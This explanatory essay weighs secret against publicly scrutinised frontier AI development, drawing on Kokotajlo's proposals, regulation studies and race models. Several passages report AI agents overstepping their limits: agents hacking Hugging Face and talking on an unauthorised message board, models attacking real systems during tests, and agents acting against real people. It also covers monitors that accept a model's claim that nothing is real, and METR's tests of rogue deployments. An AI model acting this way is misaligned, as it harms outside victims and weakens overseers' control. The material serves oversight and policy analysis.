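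Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House, because an uninformed President who heard of the project from a worried employee might shut it down, whereas one who was already involved would see the employee as a traitor. But the President could not judge the technical evidence and would hesitate to bring in experts who might leak. The group would also have to make many decisions that are not technical, such as whether the systems may report the company's own wrongdoing, whom they obey if the company and the government disagree, and whether the company may use them to win lawsuits or identify staff who talk to reporters.

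### What Kokotajlo proposes

Kokotajlo wants companies to make voluntary commitments and governments to add rules, so that nobody could build AGI in secret without breaking them:

- Chief executives would state publicly that building AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its models reached set scores on certain tests, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems on every capability of interest.
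- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company still used internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, meaning a documented argument that its systems do not endanger the public, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking the company first.

Kokotajlo expects three benefits from greater openness. Between ten and a thousand times as many people would test the safety case and study the models. A wider range of views would inform decisions about risk, although the same few people would still make them. The rest of society would know enough about what was happening to make a seizure of power harder. He is less confident in this remedy than in his diagnosis of the problem. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up the race between developers, but he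 now expects rivals to race about as hard either way.

### Which secrets companies keep

Events have supported Kokotajlo's first premise. In the September 2026 essay *Send Them In*, Leicht notes that OpenAI surprised users with GPT-6 Astra and revealed a week later that it was already using a better model internally on famous mathematical problems. According to *Model access for third parties* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price in late June 2026. However, the essay attributes much of this gap in access to government restrictions, so companies' choices are not the only cause.

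If AI progress speeds up, a delay of the same length conceals more of it. *Model access for third parties* illustrates this with a forecast from an AI Futures model. In June 2028, people with the newest model would do software research 2.8 times as fast as without AI, and people with a three-month-old model about twice as fast. By February 2029, they would be 84 and 9 times as fast. The essay warns that these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work. The forecast also comes from Kokotajlo's circle, so it isn't independent support for his view.

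The claim that leaders will want to stay quiet is too broad. OpenAI chose to advertise its mathematical model, since impressive results attract investors and staff. In the LessWrong discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader thought that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening inside the companies. Another thought progress was so predictable that outsiders could guess what a leading company was ahead on. But a developer gains much more from publishing what its model can do than from publishing how the model misbehaves or who may give it orders. Secrets about misbehavior and control matter most for Kokotajlo's argument, and announcements of impressive results would not reveal them.

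### What a small group misses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know they were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research to examine the week of the attack. Their review found that roughly 700 agents had attacked, although people had previously believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

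Anthropic had a similar experience when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' actions. It found three incidents in which models had broken into real systems during security tests, but missed a fourth from January. Staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulations, but later concluded that the models had been too ready to make that assumption. Some of its new automated monitors would have missed the worst incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

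These cases show that insiders overlook serious failures. Kokotajlo predicts that they will overlook failures a system conceals, which these cases don't show because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence. Insiders who miss unconcealed failures will probably miss concealed ones too, but so might outsiders. Kokotajlo's rough probabilities for different kinds of failure add up to 95% and use labels that don't match his list, so we can infer little from them beyond his belief that a safe result is unlikely.

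A little arithmetic shows when more reviewers would help. Suppose n people review a system, each has a chance p of spotting a given fault, and there is a chance c that they all share a blind spot. The chance that everyone misses the fault is

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

This example uses an invented value of 1% for p, each reviewer's chance of finding the fault. If the reviewers share no blind spot, 30 of them miss the fault 74% of the time and 300 miss it only 5% of the time. If there is a 20% chance of a shared blind spot, 300 reviewers miss it 24% of the time and 3,000 still miss it 20% of the time. Beyond a few hundred people, the gain comes from adding reviewers who think differently or see different evidence. This is a reason to prefer outsiders to a larger internal team, since colleagues share training and incentives. But it also suggests that a few hundred well-chosen experts could provide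 most of the benefit Kokotajlo wants from ten thousand.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion added that a deceptive system would benefit from secrecy. It could try to persuade the few people who knew about it to keep it secret, which would be harder if it had to persuade thousands of independent researchers.

### Judging a model without using it

Outsiders can find bad reasoning in a safety case without access to the model. In May 2026 METR published a review of an Anthropic report which argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR drew on some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, another LessWrong essay, distinguishes generating facts about a model from analysing facts that the company reports, and suggests that outsiders will probably generate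 only a small share of the facts when the danger is greatest. Analysts who rely on the company's facts can notice a gap in its argument, but they cannot tell whether it has left out a transcript.

Outsiders learn more about a model when they can use it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR looked at whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

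Public use of a model also provides evidence about its safety. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a secret model have no such record, however good their access. Public use is limited evidence about how a model behaves inside a company, though, because the work there is different and the model often has wider permissions.

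### Whether openness helps malicious users and rivals

Telling people about a model is much less dangerous than letting them use it. A terrorist might learn from a published test score that a model can help design a pathogen, but would not gain access to the model. Kokotajlo would keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from the public. He also argues that foreign governments will learn most of the rest by spying, and that companies and officials therefore tend to exaggerate the harm of openness.

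His riskiest proposal is access for ten thousand researchers. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that companies don't give academics versions of their models that never refuse a request, which suggests the companies consider such access dangerous. Others answered that a company could monitor the researchers and limit their use of the model. The objector largely accepted this, adding that human auditors might read about 0.1% of the transcripts.

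Later events suggest more caution about widening access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. METR (2026), an evaluator, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Outside testers can also make mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Every organisation with access adds some risk, so giving access to a few hundred researchers at well-defended institutions seems better than giving it to ten thousand at universities everywhere.

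Several readers worried more about rival companies than about terrorists. Published results could show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. One reader suspected that the companies that guard their secrets best are also the most careful in general. If so, a disclosure rule would hurt careful companies more than reckless ones.

### Confidential access as a substitute for publicity

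If experts find most of the faults and publicity carries risks, a developer could give experts access without opening the work to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement close to this. METR's team gets access similar to an employee's and publishes its conclusions, while Anthropic withholds information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require some redactions.

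The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So having access did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, which is better than relying on Anthropic's only if METR is independent.

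Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR's account of its work with the four companies also supports the critics. Any company could have left the project without the public knowing. METR depends on good relations with developers, and in some cases it held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its finding about rogue deployments was unflattering. Gyges is more persuasive on authority than on honesty, because METR can publish a warning but cannot make a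 company act on it.

A government body's findings are harder to dismiss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found during a routine security test that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published the finding in its *Incident Report*. Leicht, who wants frontier safety kept out of election campaigns, wants the US government to secure access for independent evaluators. He accepts that evaluators may grow too friendly with the companies they evaluate, but thinks this is a bigger problem while companies can choose whether to let them in.

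Leicht's plan is the best answer to Kokotajlo that excludes the public, but its evaluators could only report, and officials would still have to decide to act. Leicht expects Congress, the public and events to push the administration to adopt such a plan, so even this quiet arrangement would probably need some public attention to get started.

### What experts can't do alone

Some of the benefits Kokotajlo hopes for require only that the right experts know about a danger, while others require many people to care.

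| Task | What experts with access can do | What an attentive public adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fault in a model or its safety case | Most of the work | Very little, except evidence from ordinary use |
| Make a developer act on the finding | Recommend, or inform a regulator | A political and commercial cost for ignoring it |
| Protect an employee who speaks out | Confirm that the claim is true | A cost for anyone who retaliates |
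| Stop a seizure of power | Give warning, if they learn of the plan | People who can refuse, protest, sue or vote |

A strong regulator could partly substitute for public attention, since it can order a company to fix a fault that few voters have heard of. Courts can also protect an employee under existing law even if the public isn't paying attention. Both depend on officials willing to enforce the law. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the President sides with the company and the White House helps to discredit the employee, which leaves public attention as the main protection.

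Public attention also does little good without experts. One of Kokotajlo's readers observed that if an employee announces that an unreleased model is dangerous, people can dismiss the claim as hype because they have no credible source to check it against. An evaluator who has seen the model could confirm or refute the claim. Public pressure may also push companies to focus on the wrong problems. Another reader estimated a 2–20% chance that it would do more harm than good to spending on safety, since companies might worry about their image, lawsuits and economic complaints instead. This is one person's guess, but it shows that not everyone who favours openness assumes the public would demand the right things.

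### Why control and power give different answers

A company's leaders share the public's interest in not losing control of AI. They will usually want to know if a model has a dangerous fault, and when they don't find out, the cause is ignorance, haste or wishful thinking. Experts can correct much of that in private. Public attention helps mainly when leaders know of a fault but would rather not pay to fix it.

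Leaders who use AI to gain power already know what they are doing, and they can choose which experts to admit and what those experts see. Telling a few more insiders may make matters worse, because a President or a security agency with access could join the scheme or take it over. Leicht himself warns that a large role for national security agencies would concentrate power far from democratic oversight. Abuses could also start small. Kokotajlo imagines leaders asking their AI systems how to avoid a trial for their earlier recklessness.

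Preventing loss of control could make the concentration of power worse. If confidential reviewers helped a company remove every hidden fault from its AI system, the company's leaders would have a very capable system that reliably did what they told it. The reviewers' work would reduce the danger from the system itself but leave everyone more exposed to the people in charge of it, unless the reviewers had also examined who could give it orders.

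A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that publicity would not solve this. In the commenter's view, whoever sets the goals of a superhuman system has all the power, and by default that means the developers. Telling the President would transfer that power to the President. If the developers went public and tried to let everyone decide, either the government would take over or a badly designed vote would produce nearly random goals, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity.

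This reply is strongest if one system becomes all-powerful very quickly. Before that point, Congress can withhold money, judges can issue orders, and employees can refuse to work, but only if they know they have a reason to. The commenter is right that publicity might move power from a company to a President without spreading it. Attention therefore protects against a seizure of power only when the people who respond to it are numerous and independent of one another.

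Someone who mainly fears loss of control could reasonably accept expert review with little publicity, as long as companies could not refuse the review. Someone who fears a seizure of power should also ask that the public learn who can give orders to the strongest systems and what those people use them for. Publishing this would reveal few technical secrets, so the usual objections about terrorists and rivals hardly apply.

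## What studies of regulators show about public attention

The arguments for and against quiet development both depend on assumptions about how regulators behave when the public is watching. Nobody has tested those assumptions on frontier AI, but researchers have tested similar ones on factories, waste sites and drugs. Their results on the strength, accuracy and speed of oversight should be considered separately, because publicity that makes a regulator stricter can also lead it to focus on the wrong problems.

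The term quiet politics comes from research on company takeovers. Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Some countries let owners buy and sell companies freely, while others restrict sales to protect managers' deals with workers. Many jobs depend on these rules, but voters usually give them little attention, and organised managers have had great influence over them. The book's main finding, stated in its concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

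Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, explain why business has more influence over policy when voters pay little attention. Governments need companies' expertise to understand technical subjects, and they want companies to invest. Politicians gain little by learning about a subject that voters ignore, so they leave it to the people who already know it. Once voters care, business has to compete with other groups for influence, and a politician who sides with it may lose votes. In Switzerland, for example, executive pay became a public issue after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners started a popular initiative against high salaries in 2006. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

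This is evidence against Leicht's hope that quiet leads to good compromises, since developers have even more of the relevant expertise than most industries. But Culpepper's finding is about who wins, and a rule that business dislikes can still be clumsy. Other groups also benefit from quiet. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) discusses research that found Danish trade unions have used private negotiations effectively. AI safety specialists might do the same, although they lack the large memberships that unions can call on.

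In that article, Culpepper qualifies the original argument. Populist parties have produced a loud politics with little content, and their attacks on experts and elites weaken business without necessarily improving the rules. He also argues that public attention restrains business only if people get roughly the same news. When media outlets with different audiences cover different stories, voters can't easily press politicians on any one of them, and companies have more freedom to pursue their own interests.

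Businesses can also win public fights over taxes and regulation. Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. German banks, with support from other businesses and unions, campaigned loudly against European Union rules on how much capital banks must hold, and the EU loosened them. In both cases, companies persuaded people that a rule aimed at the rich or at banks would hurt everyone else. AI developers could make a similar argument about jobs or competition with China.

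Public argument about one subject can leave another with little attention, as it did in Hungary. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Viktor Orbán's government fought publicly over culture and immigration while keeping its arrangements with foreign manufacturers out of public debate. The politics of frontier AI could develop in the same way, with a public fight over data centres while bargaining over internal deployment happens in private.

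### When the regulator prefers quiet

Businesses benefit from low public attention partly because they usually know more than the officials who regulate them. In drug regulation, the agency can be the one that knows more. Onoda and Benoît studied this in France, Japan and the United Kingdom in *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, using statistics on salience and about 150 interviews. They argue that an agency with a lasting advantage in expertise prefers low public attention, while companies have a reason to seek publicity, because a company that cannot win a technical argument can take its case to the public and to politicians. Once companies had done this, agencies that had resisted business influence in private became much more exposed to political intervention, and more so than agencies that had been less independent to begin with.

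At present, frontier AI looks more like Culpepper's case, because developers know more about their models than any government does. That could change if governments built strong testing bodies, and a public campaign might then help a developer escape an unwelcome finding. Onoda and Benoît expect the same pattern when neither the regulator nor the company can be sure of the facts. That may already be true of the most capable models, whose behaviour surprises their own developers. So whether low public attention favours developers depends on how much the regulator knows, and could differ between countries.

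### Strength: publicity and rule-breaking

The best evidence that publicity strengthens oversight comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, but it did not announce the policy. Two regions had started in 2002.

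Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cutoff for publicising penalties as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty has probably broken the rules about as badly as one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson could therefore compare how other workplaces near each employer changed afterwards. If those near the publicised employer improved more, the press release was the likely reason.

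After an OSHA press release, other companies within about five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. By comparison, a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. The effect weakened with distance, but Johnson (2022), in a talk also called *Regulation by Shaming*, reported that employers within 50 kilometres still improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected them all. Altogether, OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Injuries also fell, so the improvement was not only in paperwork.

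Employers responded strongly to bad publicity where unions were strong and did not improve at all where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers a reason to make demands, which they have the power to insist on if they have a union. The effects were also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

None of this required workplace safety to become a leading national issue. The press releases reached people nearby who had a stake in the matter and could act on it. The study therefore supports publicity aimed at people with leverage more than widespread public attention. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to a union may be a developer's own research staff, because the developer would struggle to replace them.

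If publicity deters rule-breaking, losing a local newspaper should increase it. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested this with 33 closures of daily newspapers in the United States between 2003 and 2015. Their data covered 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities belonging to listed companies. They compared changes in violations at facilities in counties that lost a newspaper with changes at facilities elsewhere. In the three years after a closure, violations at the affected facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

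The gap between these two percentages comes partly from the method. The researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus each facility's yearly total of violations or penalties, and most facilities had no violations in a typical year. If 1.5 more facilities in every hundred each had one violation with a $15,000 penalty, which was about the median, the same method would show rises of roughly 1% in violations and 15% in penalties. There were about 16 violations per hundred facilities in an average year, so the true increase in violations could be closer to 10%. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that violations also became more serious.

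A declining local economy might have caused both the closures and the misconduct, but other results make this less likely. Misconduct increased mainly at facilities of large or heavily covered companies, and in counties whose only newspaper closed. The researchers also found more misconduct after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. They could count only the violations that regulators detected. If newspapers also help regulators detect violations, the real effect of closures is larger than the estimate.

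Governments seem to respond similarly. Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly found that political corruption increased after local newspapers closed, and that online news sites had not made up for the loss (described in George Mason University, 2024).

A newspaper can deter misconduct even if most people never read about it, because managers know that a story could attract attention. But the newspaper has to be willing to print the story. Heese and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that local newspapers were reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont, which supported them financially. Critics have a similar worry about METR, an evaluator that depends on AI developers for access.

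### Accuracy: where the money for toxic waste went

Stronger regulators are useful only if they focus on the right risks. Most of the evidence that politics distorts their priorities comes from Superfund, the cleanup programme that followed the alarm over Love Canal. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) analysed cleanups at 130 sites and found that political variables and errors in judging risk largely explained the targets regulators set for the risk remaining after cleanup. The errors fitted the availability heuristic and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Regulators also treated risks to possible future residents near a site like risks to current ones. Political factors affected how much the government spent per case of cancer prevented, especially in the least efficient cleanups.

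In *How costly is "clean"?*, Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) studied 150 sites and found that at most of them, the cleanup that regulators chose would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer and cost more than $100 million per case prevented.

Other researchers judged the Environmental Protection Agency more favourably. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup decisions under Superfund* reports on 110 sites where the agency weighed benefits against costs as far as the law allowed. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper, apparently writing about the same project, found that the agency preferred permanent solutions but limited how much extra it would pay for them. At larger sites it would spend up to about $40 million more to burn contaminated soil instead of containing it. They found little evidence that the surrounding community's social and economic make-up affected this trade-off.

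The law also caused some of the waste. The Independent Institute illustrates this with two invented sites that would each cost $200 million to clean. At one, 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, so the cleanup would prevent about one case. At the other, 40,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the cleanup would prevent about four. The law ranks sites by the risk to an individual, so the site with one expected case comes first. Officials who ignored political pressure and applied this rule would still have protected fewer people than they could have.

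The Superfund studies therefore show poor accuracy in a programme that began with public alarm, but not how accurate the same officials would have been without that alarm. Political influence can also occur without public attention, since a legislator can press an agency over a site that few voters know about.

The public also responded to evidence. *The Market Value of Reducing Cancer Risk* (Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi, 2002) tracked house prices near waste sites before and after the government released its estimates of the risk. The estimates were lower than residents had feared, and prices rose by an average of $56 to $87. The increase was small, but it was in the direction the estimates justified. Publishing good estimates may therefore be a better response to exaggerated fear than keeping people from thinking about the subject.

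### Who gives regulators evidence about AI

Regulators' accuracy also depends on the information they receive, and businesses might overwhelm them with technical material that nobody else can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in the United States, where federal agencies often invite written comments from anyone before they make a rule. They studied 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments and compared kinds of commenters, allowing for comment length.

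Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, although these may include serious technical reports. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more legal and government sources, so companies may leave the formal arguments to them.

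The researchers also checked whether commenters cited their own work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of the self-citations. These 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations, so regulators who worry about hearing one group's views repeatedly should watch particular organisations and not only industry.

These results count against the idea that businesses capture AI regulators by submitting large amounts of evidence in public comments. They don't show that businesses lack influence, because a company can also lobby in private, testify to Congress or appeal to the press. It can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and those tests may be what a regulator most needs. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether citations changed any rule, and many of the 40 proceedings have not led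 to regulation.

The agencies received 13,698 comments, and the researchers dropped 10,452 of them for being under two pages long. About 80% of the dropped comments came from individuals, and most of the rest were form comments. Even among the longer comments, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses. Wide public attention brings regulators many short statements of concern, which may show what people value, but most of the documented evidence comes from organisations. An organisation such as a university laboratory can submit a well-sourced comment even on an issue that few voters have noticed.

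### Speed: drug approval

*Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (Carpenter, 2002) found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States, approved drugs sooner when the diseases they treated received more media coverage. Carpenter treats each review as a decision about when to stop. Another month of study may reveal a danger, but it also keeps the drug from patients, who may complain. The agency should continue as long as the expected benefit of another month's evidence outweighs the drawbacks of delay. Media coverage and organised patients make delay worse for the agency, so it stops earlier.

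Congress has responded to the same pressure. Olson (2002) reports that FDA drug reviews took about two and a half years on average between 1980 and 1992. Complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led Congress to pass a law in 1992 that charged companies fees to pay for faster review. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA employees. This suggests that public attention can speed up an agency's work by winning it money, without necessarily making that work less careful.

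*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems. Reviewers may have missed dangers because they were rushed.

A faster FDA also lets companies sell their drugs sooner. People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly want a regulator that can quickly write a rule or stop a dangerous model, which the drug studies did not measure. Attention could speed up approvals and slow down restrictions, or do the reverse, depending on whose suffering people see. Patients waiting for a drug create pressure to approve it, while patients injured by one create pressure to delay approvals. News about an unreleased model that could cure diseases might push an AI regulator to approve it early, even if the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

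### Inspections and complaints

Regulators also need a way to find out that something has gone wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies, and the distinction works equally well for agencies that supervise companies. In police-patrol oversight, officials routinely examine a sample of the work, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, officials set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to raise complaints, then look into the complaints they receive.

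McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols, which rely on routine inspection. Patrols are expensive, and much of the time goes to checking work that is in order. Complaints take legislators little effort and lead them to problems that voters care about. A legislature that rarely inspects may therefore still be supervising well.

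Complaints work, however, only if an outsider sees the harm. Let v be the chance that an outsider can see a harm and a the chance that officials act on a complaint about it. The chance that complaints lead to action is then v × a. Public attention mainly raises a, because officials find it harder to ignore a complaint when voters are watching. If v is 0.5, raising a from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the chance of action from 10% to 40%. If v is 0.01, the same change increases it from 0.2% to 0.8%.

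Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company, the victim could complain. A model that secretly corrupts its developer's safety tests harms nobody outside the company until much later. The UK AI Security Institute discovered unauthorised actions by AI agents during a routine security test, a form of patrol. Employees can also raise an alarm about events that outsiders cannot see, so protecting them legally increases both v and a.

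Publicity and inspection work best together. OSHA's press releases were effective, but each one described violations that an inspector had already found. Public attention could persuade legislators to fund inspectors for frontier models and give them the right to enter developers' premises. This indirect effect may matter more than any public complaints.

### From workplace accidents to AI catastrophes

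One OSHA press release could replace many inspections because it reached many similar employers who might be next. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they already watch each other closely. Publicity about one could still change how the others behave, but it can't replace as many inspections.

Workplace violations are also common enough for regulators to learn whether a policy works, but catastrophes are too rare for that. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of none in ten years. If a better policy cut the annual risk to 0.1%, the chance of none would be 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give regulators and voters only weak evidence that the better policy was in force.

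The threat of blame also deters less when the harm would be irreversible. An employer improves its safety record because it expects to stay in business and be held responsible for the next accident. Blame is a weaker deterrent for a developer that doesn't believe its model is dangerous, and no deterrent for a group that expects to control the courts and the press. To help prevent irreversible harm, the public has to pay attention before it occurs.

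The studies of publicity apply much better to the smaller failures that may come before a catastrophe. A developer might skip a test that its safety framework requires, leave a monitor switched off, or let agents work with permissions they do not need. These failures can happen often, inspectors can find them, and the developer can correct them. Publishing them would give staff, customers and legislators something specific to object to, much as OSHA's press releases did. But this works only if the regulator has rules against these failures and enough access to find them, and if developers cannot avoid bad publicity by keeping fewer records.

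The findings on accuracy may apply more directly to AI, because they concern how people judge risks. Judging by vivid examples inflated the fear of toxic waste, and it would also lead people to neglect a danger that has no examples yet. So if attention to AI grows through data centres and chatbots, regulators may become stricter about those and learn little about unreleased models. Publishing the results of inspections at AI developers would give the public examples of the less visible danger.

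## How public attention affects the race between developers

One common argument for keeping frontier AI quiet is that when a breakthrough becomes famous, everyone else learns what is possible and that customers will pay for it. New companies then enter, investors fund them, and existing developers cut their safety work to release something sooner. If so, public attention could raise the risk of catastrophe even if it also led to better rules.

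### Rivals' responses to ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Google's response to ChatGPT fits this argument well. Google had been more cautious about letting outsiders use its AI, but it soon told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, Fortune (2023) reported. Managers declared a "code red" and reassigned staff from several departments to new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. The Decoder, relaying Bloomberg, described dozens of projects to add generative AI to Google's products.

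Google also changed how it reviewed products before release. A company presentation seen by The New York Times described a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve it more quickly. Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in a release. This is direct evidence that a rival's popular product can lead a developer to hurry its checks. But the checks were about fairness and ethics, so this isn't evidence that Google neglected tests for catastrophic risks.

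Google probably learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible, because it already had its own chatbot. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched it a few months later, and that in 2022 it still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google, according to Fortune (2025). ChatGPT's popularity showed that the public would use an imperfect chatbot. Haste could also draw public criticism, as it did when people attacked the ahistorical outputs of Google's first Gemini model. Google later put pressure on OpenAI, where Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3.

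Within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, new competitors had also started up, including xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's success encouraged their founders, but they may have been responding to technical progress that specialists could see anyway.

DeepSeek then surprised the American companies on January 20, 2025, by releasing its R1 model and a paper on its methods, both of which rivals could study immediately. Most of the public attention came about a week later, when DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's US download chart and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on January 31, but it had announced that model in December, so the date is weak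 evidence that DeepSeek made it hurry. The effect of the public attention is also hard to separate from that of the paper, which would have interested OpenAI even without press coverage.

### A model in which information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study what happens when competitors learn about one another. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

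A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of safety choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 don't know any team's capability, including their own, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But a tenth of its wins would be disasters, so its chance of winning safely would fall from 50% to 49.4%.

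If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.7 and accepts a 30% chance of disaster if it wins. Weaker teams choose less safety because they lose most races anyway, so they give up little by risking disaster in the few they might win.

If both teams know both capabilities, the size of the leader's advantage determines the risk. Call this gap Δ and the leader's safety level s. To overtake, the weaker team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader therefore lowers its safety until overtaking no longer pays:

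s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e (or full safety, if Δ/e is more than 1)

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.4 and its rival's is 1.1. The gap is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the rival's capability is only 0.2, the gap is 1.2 and the leader can choose full safety and still stay ahead. A leader that knew only its own capability would have accepted a 30% risk in both cases. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven races safer.

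The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

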